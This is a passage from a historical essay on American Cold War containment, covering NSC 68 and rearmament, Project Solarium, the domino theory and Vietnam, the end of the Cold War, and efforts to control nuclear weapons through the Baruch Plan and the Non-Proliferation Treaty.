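| 1953 | 52.8 |
| 1954 | 49.3 |
| 1955 | 42.7 |

Military spending nearly quadrupled in three years, coming close to the figure that Nitze had kept out of NSC 68. Its share of national output rose from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. The Marshall Plan, by comparison, cost about $13 billion over four years. The fighting in Korea explains only part of the rise. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the war's military cost was about $30 billion in the prices of the time, but military spending over fiscal 1951 to 1953 totalled about $81 billion more than it would have at the 1950 rate. Well over half of the increase therefore went to other purposes, including a larger American army in Europe and a larger air force. In fiscal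 1955, after the armistice of July 1953, the government was still spending three times as much on the military as before the war.

### Symmetrical and asymmetrical containment

In *Strategies of Containment* (1982), Gaddis describes the change as a shift from asymmetrical to symmetrical containment. A government practising asymmetrical containment chooses where and how to resist, while symmetrical containment commits it to resisting wherever and however the opponent acts. If Moscow armed a rebellion in a poor, distant country, a president following the asymmetrical approach might accept the loss of the country and spend the money on Japan's recovery, or put pressure on Moscow somewhere else. Under the symmetrical approach, the president would arm the threatened government and send American troops if that failed.

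Asymmetrical containment is cheaper, but leaders have to let some places fall and persuade allies and voters that those places do not matter. Leaders who can't accept such losses may answer a small attack with a threat far out of proportion to it. Symmetrical containment spares them that choice, but it requires forces for every kind of contest and lets the opponent decide when and where they spend their money. Lippmann made this complaint in 1947 about Kennan's article, which only partly deserved it. NSC 68 deserved it much more, although Nitze's team did write that the United States need not match Soviet forces item for item.

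Gaddis also objected to the order of the reasoning. Kennan had started from interests, his few industrial regions, and then looked for what threatened them, whereas Nitze's team started from the threat. If frustrating the Kremlin is itself the interest, anything the Kremlin wants becomes worth defending, and the list of interests grows whenever the Kremlin acts or seems about to. Korea went from outside the perimeter to the site of a major war in under six months, although its economic and geographic importance to the United States had not grown. A government that tried to match every advance in a rival's military AI would be reasoning the same way.

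A shortage of money had previously forced officials to choose between commitments. Leon Keyserling, Truman's chief economic adviser, believed the government could make the economy grow fast enough to pay for both rearmament and higher living standards. Gaddis argues that this belief removed much of the pressure to choose. He has a good case, because when officials define the country's interests by what the enemy threatens and assume that resources can be expanded, any limit on their commitments has to come from outside the doctrine.

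The drafters were also vague about when the effort could stop. They expected no lasting relief until the Soviet system changed, which might take decades. In August 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked what the country's aims would be in a global war. Nitze's staff began a paper, NSC 79, that considered American supremacy, world government and a balance of power. Acheson stopped the work because he feared a leak. Wilson finds it remarkable that officials who declared they intended to win the Cold War could not deliberate about what victory would be.

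### Why containment became military

Historians disagree about how much of this anyone intended. Samuel Wells, in *Sounding the Tocsin* (1979), read NSC 68 as a call to action that deliberately overstated the Soviet threat to shake the government out of its habits. The participants' own words support him. SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, quotes Acheson as saying the purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" so that the president could make a decision and get it carried out. In his memoirs Acheson admitted to making the case "clearer than truth". Nitze said in 1953 that only one per cent of the information in the paper was really secret. He had wanted Truman to publish it, and had written the passages on freedom and slavery to win over Congress and the public. Deliberate alarm therefore explains the paper's tone better than it explains the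 build-up, because Truman had the paper for eleven weeks and still kept to his budget.

Robert Jervis argued in *The Impact of the Korean War on the Cold War* (1980) that high military budgets, large American forces in NATO, lasting hostility to China and commitments around the world all followed from the Korean War, and that no other event then in prospect would have produced them. If he is right, containment became military almost by accident, because Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, persuaded Stalin to let him attack a country that Washington had seemed not to value. The timing fits Jervis's argument very well, but the war does not by itself explain why Washington spent most of the new money on things other than the war. Officials were ready to do so partly because Nitze had already made the case for it.

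Melvyn Leffler, in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), traces that case further back. He argues that American officials had wanted decisive superiority over the Soviet Union since the end of the Second World War, and meant to secure it by tying Western Europe, western Germany and Japan to the United States. Those industrial regions needed markets and raw materials. Japan's recovery seemed to depend on Southeast Asia, and Europe's on Middle Eastern oil, so defending the industrial regions led officials to involve themselves in poorer countries too. Leffler therefore finds little new in the aims of NSC 68. Even Kennan had wanted "a preponderance of strength" in 1946. This helps explain why officials sought so much when they had the chance, but it can't explain the jump in spending, because they had pursued the same superiority in 1948 and 1949 on a quarter of the 1953 budget or less.

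In *America's Cold War* (2009), Campbell Craig and Fredrik Logevall emphasize domestic politics. They argue that the United States was safer than its leaders claimed and that containment had largely succeeded in Europe by 1950. Politicians kept exaggerating the danger because toughness won votes and military contracts brought jobs to their districts. Events in early 1950 fit this argument. Republicans were blaming Truman for the communist victory in China, a jury had convicted the former State Department official Alger Hiss of perjury in a spying case, and on 9 February Senator Joseph McCarthy alleged that 205 communists were working in the department. But voters who feared communists also disliked taxes, and until June Truman gave more weight to the budget.

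Jervis best explains the date of the build-up and its speed. Without the invasion, none of the other accounts can explain why Truman was cautious in April but signed in September. But a war in Korea need not have led to a larger army in Germany. That step also required officials who already saw the two places as parts of one front, and a political climate that made it dangerous to look soft. People who want a limited containment policy therefore have to consider which more ambitious plans will be ready when a crisis comes.

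### Nitze's case, and what Americans would not pay for

Kennan considered NSC 68 too rigid, simplistic and militaristic, according to *George Kennan, Containment and the Cold War*, from the diplomatic oral history organization ADST. American Heritage's *The Great Foreign-Policy Fight* recounts how he and Nitze disagreed about the Soviet Union and the bomb for forty years but remained friends. Nitze's team made a serious argument that containment, which it described as a policy of gradual coercion, was "no more than a policy of bluff" without superior military strength. Kennan's own theory implied something similar, and the two men really differed over how much strength was enough and what kind it should be. Nitze could point to June 1950, when North Korea invaded weakly defended South Korea, and to Western Europe, where governments that doubted American protection might have sought their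 own terms with Moscow.

Nitze's team wanted the build-up to start first, after which the United States might usefully propose talks from a better position. This order is reasonable if someone can recognize when the position is good enough, but Nitze never thought it was. In January 1953, with defence outlays near their peak, he sent Acheson a gloomy memorandum about the country's remaining vulnerabilities. He had already complained that the government's military programmes had never matched its stated objectives.

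Aaron Friedberg explains much of that gap in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000). The title refers to a 1941 warning by the political scientist Harold Lasswell that constant danger could turn modern societies into states run by specialists in violence. Friedberg argues that the United States avoided this in large part because Americans distrusted central government. Congress raised taxes for the Korean War, but further increases met strong resistance. Congress never enacted universal military training, Truman's plan to give all young men a period of military instruction. The government did little to carry out proposals to move factories away from likely targets or build shelters for most of the population. The armed forces bought most of their weapons from private companies instead of making them in government arsenals.

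Friedberg argues that these limits pushed the United States towards nuclear deterrence, which required fewer soldiers and less money than the conventional forces Nitze wanted. He also thinks the limits helped the country outlast the Soviet Union, whose leaders faced no such resistance. The build-up does seem to have stopped well short of what was possible. Fourteen per cent of national output was a heavy burden, but NSC 68 said the United States could devote more than 50 per cent to military purposes and foreign aid in an emergency, as it had in the Second World War.

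However, distrust of the state did most to limit taxes and conscription, which voters felt directly, and did little to stop the growth of the covert office, which they did not know about. It also led the government to favour bombs over soldiers, which made containment cheaper to maintain but would have made any general war far more destructive.

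## 1953 to 1991: how containment widened, lasted and ended

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, military spending was close to its peak, and he thought the economy could not sustain it for long. Some of his senior officials wanted to keep containing the Soviet Union, while others wanted to roll back its power. That summer he had three teams debate the question in an exercise called Project Solarium.

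The teams met in secret at the National War College for about five weeks. They all had the same documents and intelligence, and each had to make the best case for one policy.

| Team | Chairman | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| A | George Kennan | Contain the Soviet Union mainly by political means, concentrate on Europe, rely on allies and avoid large military commitments elsewhere |
| B | James McCormack | Warn Moscow that any aggression it sponsored would lead to general war, and rely more on nuclear weapons and less on allies |
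| C | Richard Conolly | Reduce Soviet power and territory everywhere, by any means available |

The president's advisers refused to consider a fourth option, which was to give Moscow two years to come to terms or face general war.

Eisenhower chose a position closest to Team A's. He concluded that the Soviet Union was a long-term danger rather than an imminent one, and that the danger would shrink if the United States acted prudently. He rejected Team C's approach because of the number of people such a war would kill. His new directive, NSC 162/2, kept containment and the alliances but relied heavily on the relatively cheap threat of massive nuclear retaliation. The administration called this policy the New Look, and in Gaddis's terms it was a return to asymmetrical containment.

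Eisenhower accepted a draw in Korea and did not threaten force when Hungarians rose against Soviet rule in 1956. These decisions seem to contradict Robert Kaplan's claim, in The National Interest's *Kennan's Containment Strategy*, that the New Look committed Eisenhower to rolling back communism whenever possible.

Solarium is a rare case of a government deliberately reviewing containment. The supporters of rollback lost, but they got a full hearing, which probably made the result easier for them to accept. The review settled how to continue containment without deciding when it should end. No team had the job of arguing for a settlement with Moscow, although Stalin had died in March.

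### From Europe to Indochina

The United States first became involved in Vietnam for the sake of Europe. *Misadventure Revisited* (Betts, 1983) recounts that Truman began paying for France's war against the Vietnamese communists in 1950. American officials disliked French colonialism, but they needed France in NATO. The Korean War then persuaded them that communist leaders were willing to conquer countries. Eisenhower increased the payments, and after the French withdrew he committed the United States to the new government of South Vietnam. Officials then needed a reason other than France to defend a poor country far from any industrial centre.

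In *The President's News Conference*, held on 7 April while communist forces were besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, Eisenhower (1954) described a row of dominoes in which the fall of the first makes it certain that the last will fall quickly. He said the world would lose Indochina's tin, tungsten and rubber, and that Burma, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Indonesia might fall next. Communist forces would then threaten Australia, New Zealand and the island chain from Japan to the Philippines. Japan, having lost the region it traded with, would have to turn to the communist countries to survive.

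Even someone who shared Kennan's concern for Japan and the other industrial regions could therefore conclude that Indochina had to be held. The domino theory could connect almost any country to an important one through a long enough chain of countries in between.

However, the argument holds only if each fall leads to the next. Suppose Japan is five steps from Indochina and each fall makes the next 80 per cent likely. The chance that Japan falls is then 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. That would be a serious risk but far from the certainty Eisenhower described, and the United States could use the time between falls to strengthen the next country. At the same news conference, Eisenhower said that no outside country could really help unless it was doing something the local people wanted, and that no nation should try to handle Indochina alone. He did not send American forces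 to save the French.

By the mid-1960s, officials relied more on an argument about credibility. They argued that even if South Vietnam itself mattered little, the United States had promised to protect it, and if it broke that promise, its allies would doubt its other promises and its enemies would test them. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, weighted American aims in a draft of his *Plan of Action for South Vietnam* (1965): 70 per cent for avoiding a humiliating defeat that would hurt America's reputation as a guarantor, 20 per cent for keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 per cent for giving the South Vietnamese a better life.

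Officials had combined the two arguments in 1964, in *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam*. They feared for countries from India to Japan if South Vietnam fell. They also thought that American involvement since 1954 had made a defeat more damaging, because other countries now saw Vietnam as a test of whether the United States could help a government beat a communist insurgency. Acting on this argument about reputation strengthened it, because each soldier sent to protect America's reputation put more of that reputation at stake. Pointing out that South Vietnam itself had little value could not answer the argument, which did not depend on that value.

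### Testing the dominoes

The CIA doubted the domino theory before President Johnson sent combat troops to Vietnam. In *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a 'Domino Effect'* (1964), its analysts judged that if those two countries fell, no other country in the region, except possibly Cambodia, would quickly turn communist. Any further spread would take time, and events might turn against the communists in the meantime. The analysts expected profound damage to the American position in the Far East, according to *CIA report challenges domino theory*, a summary on the History channel's website. But they thought that American bases in the Pacific, and allies such as Japan and the Philippines, could still deter China and North Vietnam.

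According to *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam*, officials examined the effects of losing in detail only once between 1965 and January 1969, in a 33-page report that the CIA's director sent Johnson in September 1967. Its analysts expected lasting damage but thought the risks were more limited and controllable than most people had argued. Harold Ford, a former CIA estimates officer, recalls in *The US Decision To Go Big* that such findings influenced policymakers less than the concepts, true or mythical, that they already firmly held.

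In 1975 communists took over South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines did not become communist, and within four years communist Vietnam had invaded communist Cambodia and communist China had attacked Vietnam. In defence of the war, Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister, argued that American intervention gave neighbouring countries a decade to grow stronger. Indonesia's army had also destroyed the country's large communist party during that decade. Events after 1975 are therefore an imperfect guide to what would have happened if South Vietnam had fallen in 1965.

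*Dominoes and Bandwagons* (1991), a collection edited by Robert Jervis and Jack Snyder, examines whether fear of falling dominoes was a rational response to danger, a psychological reaction or a tactic in domestic politics. One contributor, Stephen Walt, studied alliances in Southwest Asia. The domino theory holds only if frightened countries "bandwagon", or join the side that seems to be winning, but Walt found that they more often "balance", or join others against whoever threatens them. Another contributor, Ted Hopf, studied what Soviet leaders and experts concluded from American defeats in poor countries. The credibility argument holds only if they concluded that Washington would also give way in places like Western Europe or Japan, and Hopf found little sign that they did.

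Public statements may not show what Soviet leaders privately believed, so Hopf's evidence is not conclusive. The Soviet Union and its allies also gained ground in Angola, Ethiopia and Yemen in the 1970s, which many Americans blamed on lost resolve after Vietnam. A defeat in one poor country may well have encouraged Moscow to seek gains in others. But those gains did not bring down any of the industrial countries whose safety had first made Americans worry about dominoes.

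The domino theory also assumed that each new communist government would add to Soviet power. In 1967 Kennan told senators that this had gradually stopped being true between 1948 and 1958, as communist countries began to follow their own national interests (National Educational Television, *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearings*). Betts defends the officials of the time on this point, saying they knew that China and the Soviet Union had quarrelled but believed both still wanted violent revolution abroad. He also doubts that Washington could have reached an understanding with Beijing before Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on their border in 1969.

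### Kennan against the war

Johnson sent the first ground combat units to Vietnam in March 1965 and had 184,000 troops there by the end of the year. In February 1966 J. William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, held televised hearings on the war, and Kennan testified on the 10th. According to the U.S. Senate's *Vietnam Hearings*, he feared war with China and so advised withdrawing as soon as the United States could do so without "inordinate damage" to its prestige or to stability in the region. That condition shows Kennan cared about credibility too, though he was willing to sacrifice much less for it than Johnson was.

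One senator asked what the United States could do, other than use force, against countries that seemed to respect nothing else. Kennan replied, according to *George F. Kennan on the Escalation in Afghanistan* (2009), that outside help works only for people determined to fight on without it. Once they leave most of the burden to the Americans, he thought, the cause is lost, and foreign troops only add to the confusion. In testimony included in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Great Debate of 1966* (1966), Secretary of State Dean Rusk argued that the South Vietnamese were entitled to decide their own future. This did not really answer Kennan's doubt that an American army could give them that chance, however much they deserved it.

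Approval of Johnson's handling of the war fell from 63 to 49 per cent during the four weeks of the hearings, though they did not immediately reduce his support in the Senate. He was angry enough to have the FBI investigate whether Fulbright was a communist agent or a dupe.

A year later, Kennan explained in a speech how the war differed from the containment he had planned in 1947 (The Harvard Crimson, *Kennan Attacks Asian Containment As a 'National Inadvertance' Urges Rational, Deliberate Policy*). His staff had not appealed to law or morality, so it could rank countries by importance. Johnson's officials said they were resisting "aggression" as such, which committed them to fight it anywhere. Kennan also thought that nobody had really chosen the war, because Washington had taken a long series of partial decisions without understanding where they led.

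### A system that worked

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts dispute that last point in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979). They argue that the policy failed but the decision-making system worked, whereas most accounts blamed the defeat on bad decision-making. Six administrations believed that the United States must not lose Vietnam to communism. Shared values and political and bureaucratic pressures in Washington sustained that commitment for 25 years, as they were supposed to. With few exceptions, the leaders were realistic, even pessimistic, about their chances.

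The figures in Betts's later essay support this. In late 1965 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, privately estimated that the war might need 600,000 American troops by 1967, and admitted that even this number would not guarantee success. In 1967 the generals told Johnson that the war would remain an indecisive "meat-grinder" at current troop levels. They said it might last three years with another 95,000 men, or two with another 195,000. Johnson sent 55,000. He was afraid of drawing China into the war, wrecking his social programmes and being attacked at home by both hawks and doves, so he kept choosing enough force to avoid defeat but too little to win.

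Kennan was wrong, then, that officials had no idea what they were getting into, but right that they decided one step at a time. Each time, Johnson weighed the next step against the shame of losing now. He never had to weigh the whole war against the value of South Vietnam. Betts considers the early phase of such a commitment crucial, because presidents then give their word and take the first losses. But that is also when they know least about the long-range consequences, and when the alternative looks worse than it will once the losses have grown.

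Richard Neustadt complained that the White House staff never seriously studied the option of getting out. Betts replied that leaked news of such a study would have destroyed confidence in the commitment. Both are probably right. Asking whether to continue a policy becomes more dangerous the more that policy depends on looking resolute. Eisenhower avoided this problem with Solarium by keeping the exercise secret, and the government did not acknowledge it until 1985.

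### Why containment outlasted Vietnam

In 1947 Kennan asked his readers to suppose that containment would last ten to fifteen years, but the Soviet Union lasted until 1991, 44 years later. Voters and politicians who had turned against the war still did not abandon the policy behind it.

Containment lasted partly because the adversary was easy to see. Soviet troops stood in the middle of Germany and put down uprisings in Eastern Europe, and Soviet missiles could reach American cities, so nobody had to explain an abstract risk to voters. Alliances and permanent institutions also made containment hard to stop. In 1971, with the Vietnam War deeply unpopular, Senator Mike Mansfield proposed bringing home half of the 300,000 American troops in Europe by the end of the year. Nixon's White House lobbied hard against the proposal, and the Senate rejected it by 61 votes to 36. West European governments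 had built their defences around those troops, which made withdrawing them a much bigger decision than keeping them there.

Kaplan, in The National Interest, puts more weight on American leaders' agreement to rule out both a war with the Soviet Union and a retreat into isolation, which left containment. The leaders of the late 1940s could agree easily because they were a small group with similar schooling and wartime experience. The hydrogen bomb then strengthened the agreement by making war between the two powers almost unthinkable. Nine presidents of both parties kept to it, though it offered little guidance in any particular crisis. Supporters and opponents of intervention in Vietnam could both cite containment. That vagueness did a great deal of harm in Asia, but it also let new presidents change the policy considerably without disowning it.

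Later presidents changed containment several times. Kennedy and Johnson thought Eisenhower's nuclear threats were too blunt for small conflicts, so they prepared to meet each challenge with proportionate force. Betts traces the bombing of North Vietnam partly to this theory of limited war, whose supporters badly underestimated Hanoi's determination. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger moved back towards a cheaper, more selective policy. They withdrew from Vietnam, opened relations with China to put pressure on Moscow, and pursued détente, a relaxation of tension with the Soviet Union through arms control, trade and regular summits. The trade caused quarrels among the allies.

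Détente also led to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. Soviet leaders had wanted a European conference to confirm the postwar borders, and many in the West feared it would. But the agreement also contained promises on human rights, and dissidents in the Soviet bloc could then hold their governments to them. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev could not repudiate the promises without discrediting himself. The Final Act came closer than any other Cold War measure to Kennan's idea of influencing the regime from within, which Western leaders had hardly expected.

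American opinion hardened again after the Soviet gains in Africa and the invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Ronald Reagan greatly enlarged a military build-up that had begun under Jimmy Carter. His 1983 directive, NSDD-75, aimed to "contain and over time reverse Soviet expansionism", but it also provided for negotiation, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles. In *Kennan's X Marks the Spot* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2024), Michael Kimmage praises the patience that containment required over four decades but thinks the United States often applied the policy overzealously. Changes in policy kept the excesses from becoming permanent, but they could be very slow. The United States fought in Vietnam for eight years after Johnson sent the first combat troops.

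There was also no agreement on what counted as success. At the hearing in 1967, Kennan said that the changes he had hoped for in Soviet communism twenty years earlier had come, and that they made a peaceful adjustment possible. By his own standard, it was time to start winding down containment. But Soviet tanks crushed a reform movement in Czechoslovakia the following year, and the Cold War went on for more than two decades. "Mellowing" was too vague a test for officials to judge whether Kennan or his opponents were right.

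### Why the Cold War ended

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in 1985. He allowed more open debate, made deep concessions on arms, withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan and in 1989 let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Scholars still disagree about how much of this the United States caused.

Reagan's admirers credit outside pressure, arguing that his military build-up, his planned missile shield and his aid to Afghan guerrillas convinced Soviet leaders that they could not keep up. If so, containment worked best when the United States pushed hardest, and the moderation of the 1970s delayed its success. The timing gives this view some support, but the CIA's estimates show no surge in Soviet military spending to match Reagan's. That makes it hard to argue that he ruined the Soviet economy by forcing it to spend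 more on its military. The economy had also been slowing since well before he took office.

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasise that slowdown in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). They argue that the Soviet Union was falling steadily behind while spending perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of its output on defence, against about 6 per cent in the United States. Western companies were also spreading research and production across many countries, and the Soviet bloc, shut out of these networks, fell further behind in technology. Even many conservative Soviet officials accepted that the country had to retrench. This account supports Kennan's claim about internal decay, though not his timetable. It implies that containment succeeded mainly because the West maintained it while the Soviet Union declined, so much of the fighting in poor countries was probably unnecessary.

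Soviet decline can explain why the country's leaders needed relief, but not why they let Eastern Europe go without using force. Robert English made this objection to Brooks and Wohlforth in 2002, arguing that a different leader could have responded to the same problems with repression. The communist governments of Cuba and North Korea survived the 1990s even though their countries were poorer.

In *Who Won the Cold War?* (1992), Daniel Deudney and John Ikenberry emphasize Gorbachev's choices and the international situation he faced. Nuclear weapons protected the Soviet Union from invasion, and the Western democracies seemed unlikely to attack, so he could take risks that earlier Russian rulers could not. They think Reagan helped most through his dislike of nuclear weapons and his willingness to negotiate. On this view, containment worked to the extent that it left Moscow a safe way out. George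 H. W. Bush's refusal to gloat in 1989 fits both their argument and Kennan's earlier advice not to humiliate an opponent who gives way.

Kennan went further in a newspaper article of October 1992, calling it silly to suppose that any American administration could have decided the course of a huge political upheaval in another great country. He thought Cold War extremism had tended to "delay rather than hasten" change by strengthening Soviet hardliners. In 1998, protesting against NATO's expansion into Eastern Europe, he credited the Russian people with "the greatest bloodless revolution in history" (quoted in Kimmage and Rojansky, *A Kennan for Our Times*). Kennan was hardly a neutral judge, and it is difficult to show that a gentler American policy would have produced a reformer like Gorbachev sooner.

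Economic decline best explains why the Soviet Union had to change, and Gorbachev best explains why it changed when it did and with so little bloodshed. The case that Reagan's pressure caused the change is weaker, but the case for pressure over the whole period is stronger. By protecting Western Europe and Japan, containment kept Moscow from using their industry to relieve its economic troubles, and let Soviet citizens see a prosperous alternative. That protection was largely in place by the mid-1950s, and the Vietnam War contributed little to it.

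### The costs of success

People who call containment a success usually judge it by what happened to the United States and the Soviet Union. The war in Korea killed more than 33,000 Americans and probably over two million Koreans. Ray McGovern, in *Heeding George Kennan's Wise Advice*, puts the dead in Vietnam at 58,000 Americans and two to three million Vietnamese. The CIA helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and authoritarian rulers governed both countries for decades afterwards. The two powers also came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, when neither could be sure of controlling the other's next move.

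Containment's defenders reply that the great powers never fought the war that many people in 1950 expected. Two such wars had killed tens of millions in the previous forty years, and a third would have been fought with nuclear weapons. If containment prevented that war, it might have prevented more harm than it caused, even counting Korea and Vietnam. But the peace may owe much to the bomb itself and to the caution of particular leaders. Kaplan notes that Eisenhower's advisers repeatedly urged him to use nuclear weapons, over Korea, Dien Bien Phu and the islands off China, and that he refused each time. Those advisers were also carrying out containment, so the doctrine alone would not have kept the peace.

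## 1946 to the present: containing nuclear weapons technology

American officials were trying to contain nuclear weapons technology more than a year before Kennan's article gave containment its name. They wanted to keep atomic weapons from spreading, even to friendly countries, and some hoped to abolish them. The Soviet Union helped with the effort to stop their spread for part of the Cold War, and that effort has continued in the 35 years since the Soviet collapse.

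### The plan for international ownership

In December 1945 the Soviet government accepted an American proposal for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviets insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, because they had a veto there. The State Department then asked a panel under David Lilienthal, head of a large public power agency, to work out what the United States should propose. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied the central idea.

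In the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, the panel assumed that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so inspectors in a country with its own atomic industry would have to guess what its government intended. The panel therefore recommended international ownership. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study written with AI in mind, describes how this would have worked. A UN authority would own all uranium and other raw materials and run every activity with a military use, while states could operate power plants under licence. Any state running its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever its reasons. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none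 would start far ahead of the others.

Two of the technical assumptions were wrong. Experts then thought uranium ore was rare and therefore easy to control, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it proved to be common. The panel also believed the authority could "denature" reactor fuel to make it unusable in a bomb, which is impossible.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, and Baruch toughened it. His version promised violators swift punishment that no country could veto, possibly including atomic attack. It also began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had given up anything of comparable value. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what it wanted and then stopped. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains that the United States would eliminate its stockpile only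 once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss controls. Baruch's order required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the Americans kept their bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm without a way to check what the Soviets were building. The two governments also argued at length about the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe consider almost worthless because the only real penalty for a great power would have been war.

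The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarizes Stalin's papers on the talks. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. In October a Soviet scientist warned that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification, and Stalin soon approved a proposal for inspection bodies, though within the Security Council system. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. At the end of 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

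Zaidi and Dafoe argue that by mid-1946 Truman's administration had also lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Baruch's changes gave Moscow good reasons to refuse, but a less demanding plan would probably have failed too. Stalin wanted his own bomb, and Truman would not disarm without guarantees that Stalin could not get one.

### Secrecy

While the talks continued, Congress tried to contain the technology by law. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, put atomic energy under a civilian commission and forbade Americans to share information about atomic weapons with any foreign country. The ban applied even to Britain, although its scientists had helped build the wartime bomb and Franklin Roosevelt had promised Winston Churchill that cooperation would continue after the war. Most members of Congress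 did not know about that promise.

The law came too late to keep the main secrets from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Soviet agents a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the device the Soviets tested in August 1949 closely followed the American design. Two senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years.

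Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952. Its leaders might have wanted one anyway, but the McMahon Act strengthened their argument that they could not rely on Washington. The policy thus delayed an ally by a few years. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb on its own, Congress in effect rewarded it by reopening full cooperation. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964.

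### From Atoms for Peace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1953 secrecy was clearly failing, and Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme offered other countries reactors, fuel and training if they promised to use them peacefully. It led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The programme gave the United States some influence over foreign nuclear industries, but it also trained people and spread equipment that could serve a weapons programme.

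The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned the bargain into general law. It recognizes only five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and every member agrees to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

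American and Soviet diplomats drafted much of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty together. To get Soviet agreement, the United States had to abandon a plan for a jointly owned NATO nuclear fleet, which the Soviets feared would give West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. The treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Members can still leave on three months' notice.

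India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and it called the test a peaceful explosion. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. They agreed to require inspection of what they sold and to show restraint in selling plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. The Soviet Union was a founding member, even though CoCom, a Western export-control body, was restricting what it could buy.

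### Why there are nine nuclear states

In March 1963, when four countries had tested the bomb, Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 might have it in the 1970s. In 2026, nine do: the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not admit to having any. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen if such efforts failed, so the gap between nine and 25 doesn't measure how much the efforts achieved. Some countries, including Sweden, also gave up their weapons research partly for their own reasons.

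The difficulty of making bomb material slowed everyone down. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and a weapon typically needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb. About three and a half tonnes of natural uranium contain that much, which is not much ore, but separating it takes an industrial plant that is hard to build and to hide. Even with centrifuge designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had taken from his employer in the Netherlands, Pakistan needed most of a decade to make enough for a weapon. The panel of 1946 was therefore wrong about the ore but right that bomb-making had a bottleneck. But the bottleneck cannot explain the restraint of West Germany or Japan, because both learned to enrich uranium and extract plutonium.

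Inspection made cheating riskier. IAEA inspectors check a country's records against its nuclear material and use seals and cameras to detect diversion. For decades they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared, and Iraq ran a secret programme alongside its inspected one until the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then gained wider powers in countries that agreed to them. In 1992 its inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was inconsistent. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the problem, but other governments could not agree on an acceptable way to stop the programme.

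Many countries that could have built a bomb had an American promise of protection instead, which Washington could threaten to withdraw. In the 1970s South Korea, alarmed by American troop withdrawals, arranged to buy a plutonium extraction plant from France. American officials warned that the deal would endanger South Korea's whole relationship with the United States, and Seoul cancelled the purchase. The historian Hal Brands, in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), asks how much of the restraint in South Korea and West Germany came from the American promise and how much from the troops who made it believable.

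Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain how the superpowers enforced the rules together. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied voluntarily, as long as their neighbours did too. A few wanted the bomb regardless and would comply only if coerced. If only one superpower had restrained its allies, the other could have taken advantage, so each needed the other to take part. In August 1977, for example, the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and Western governments pressed South Africa to stop.

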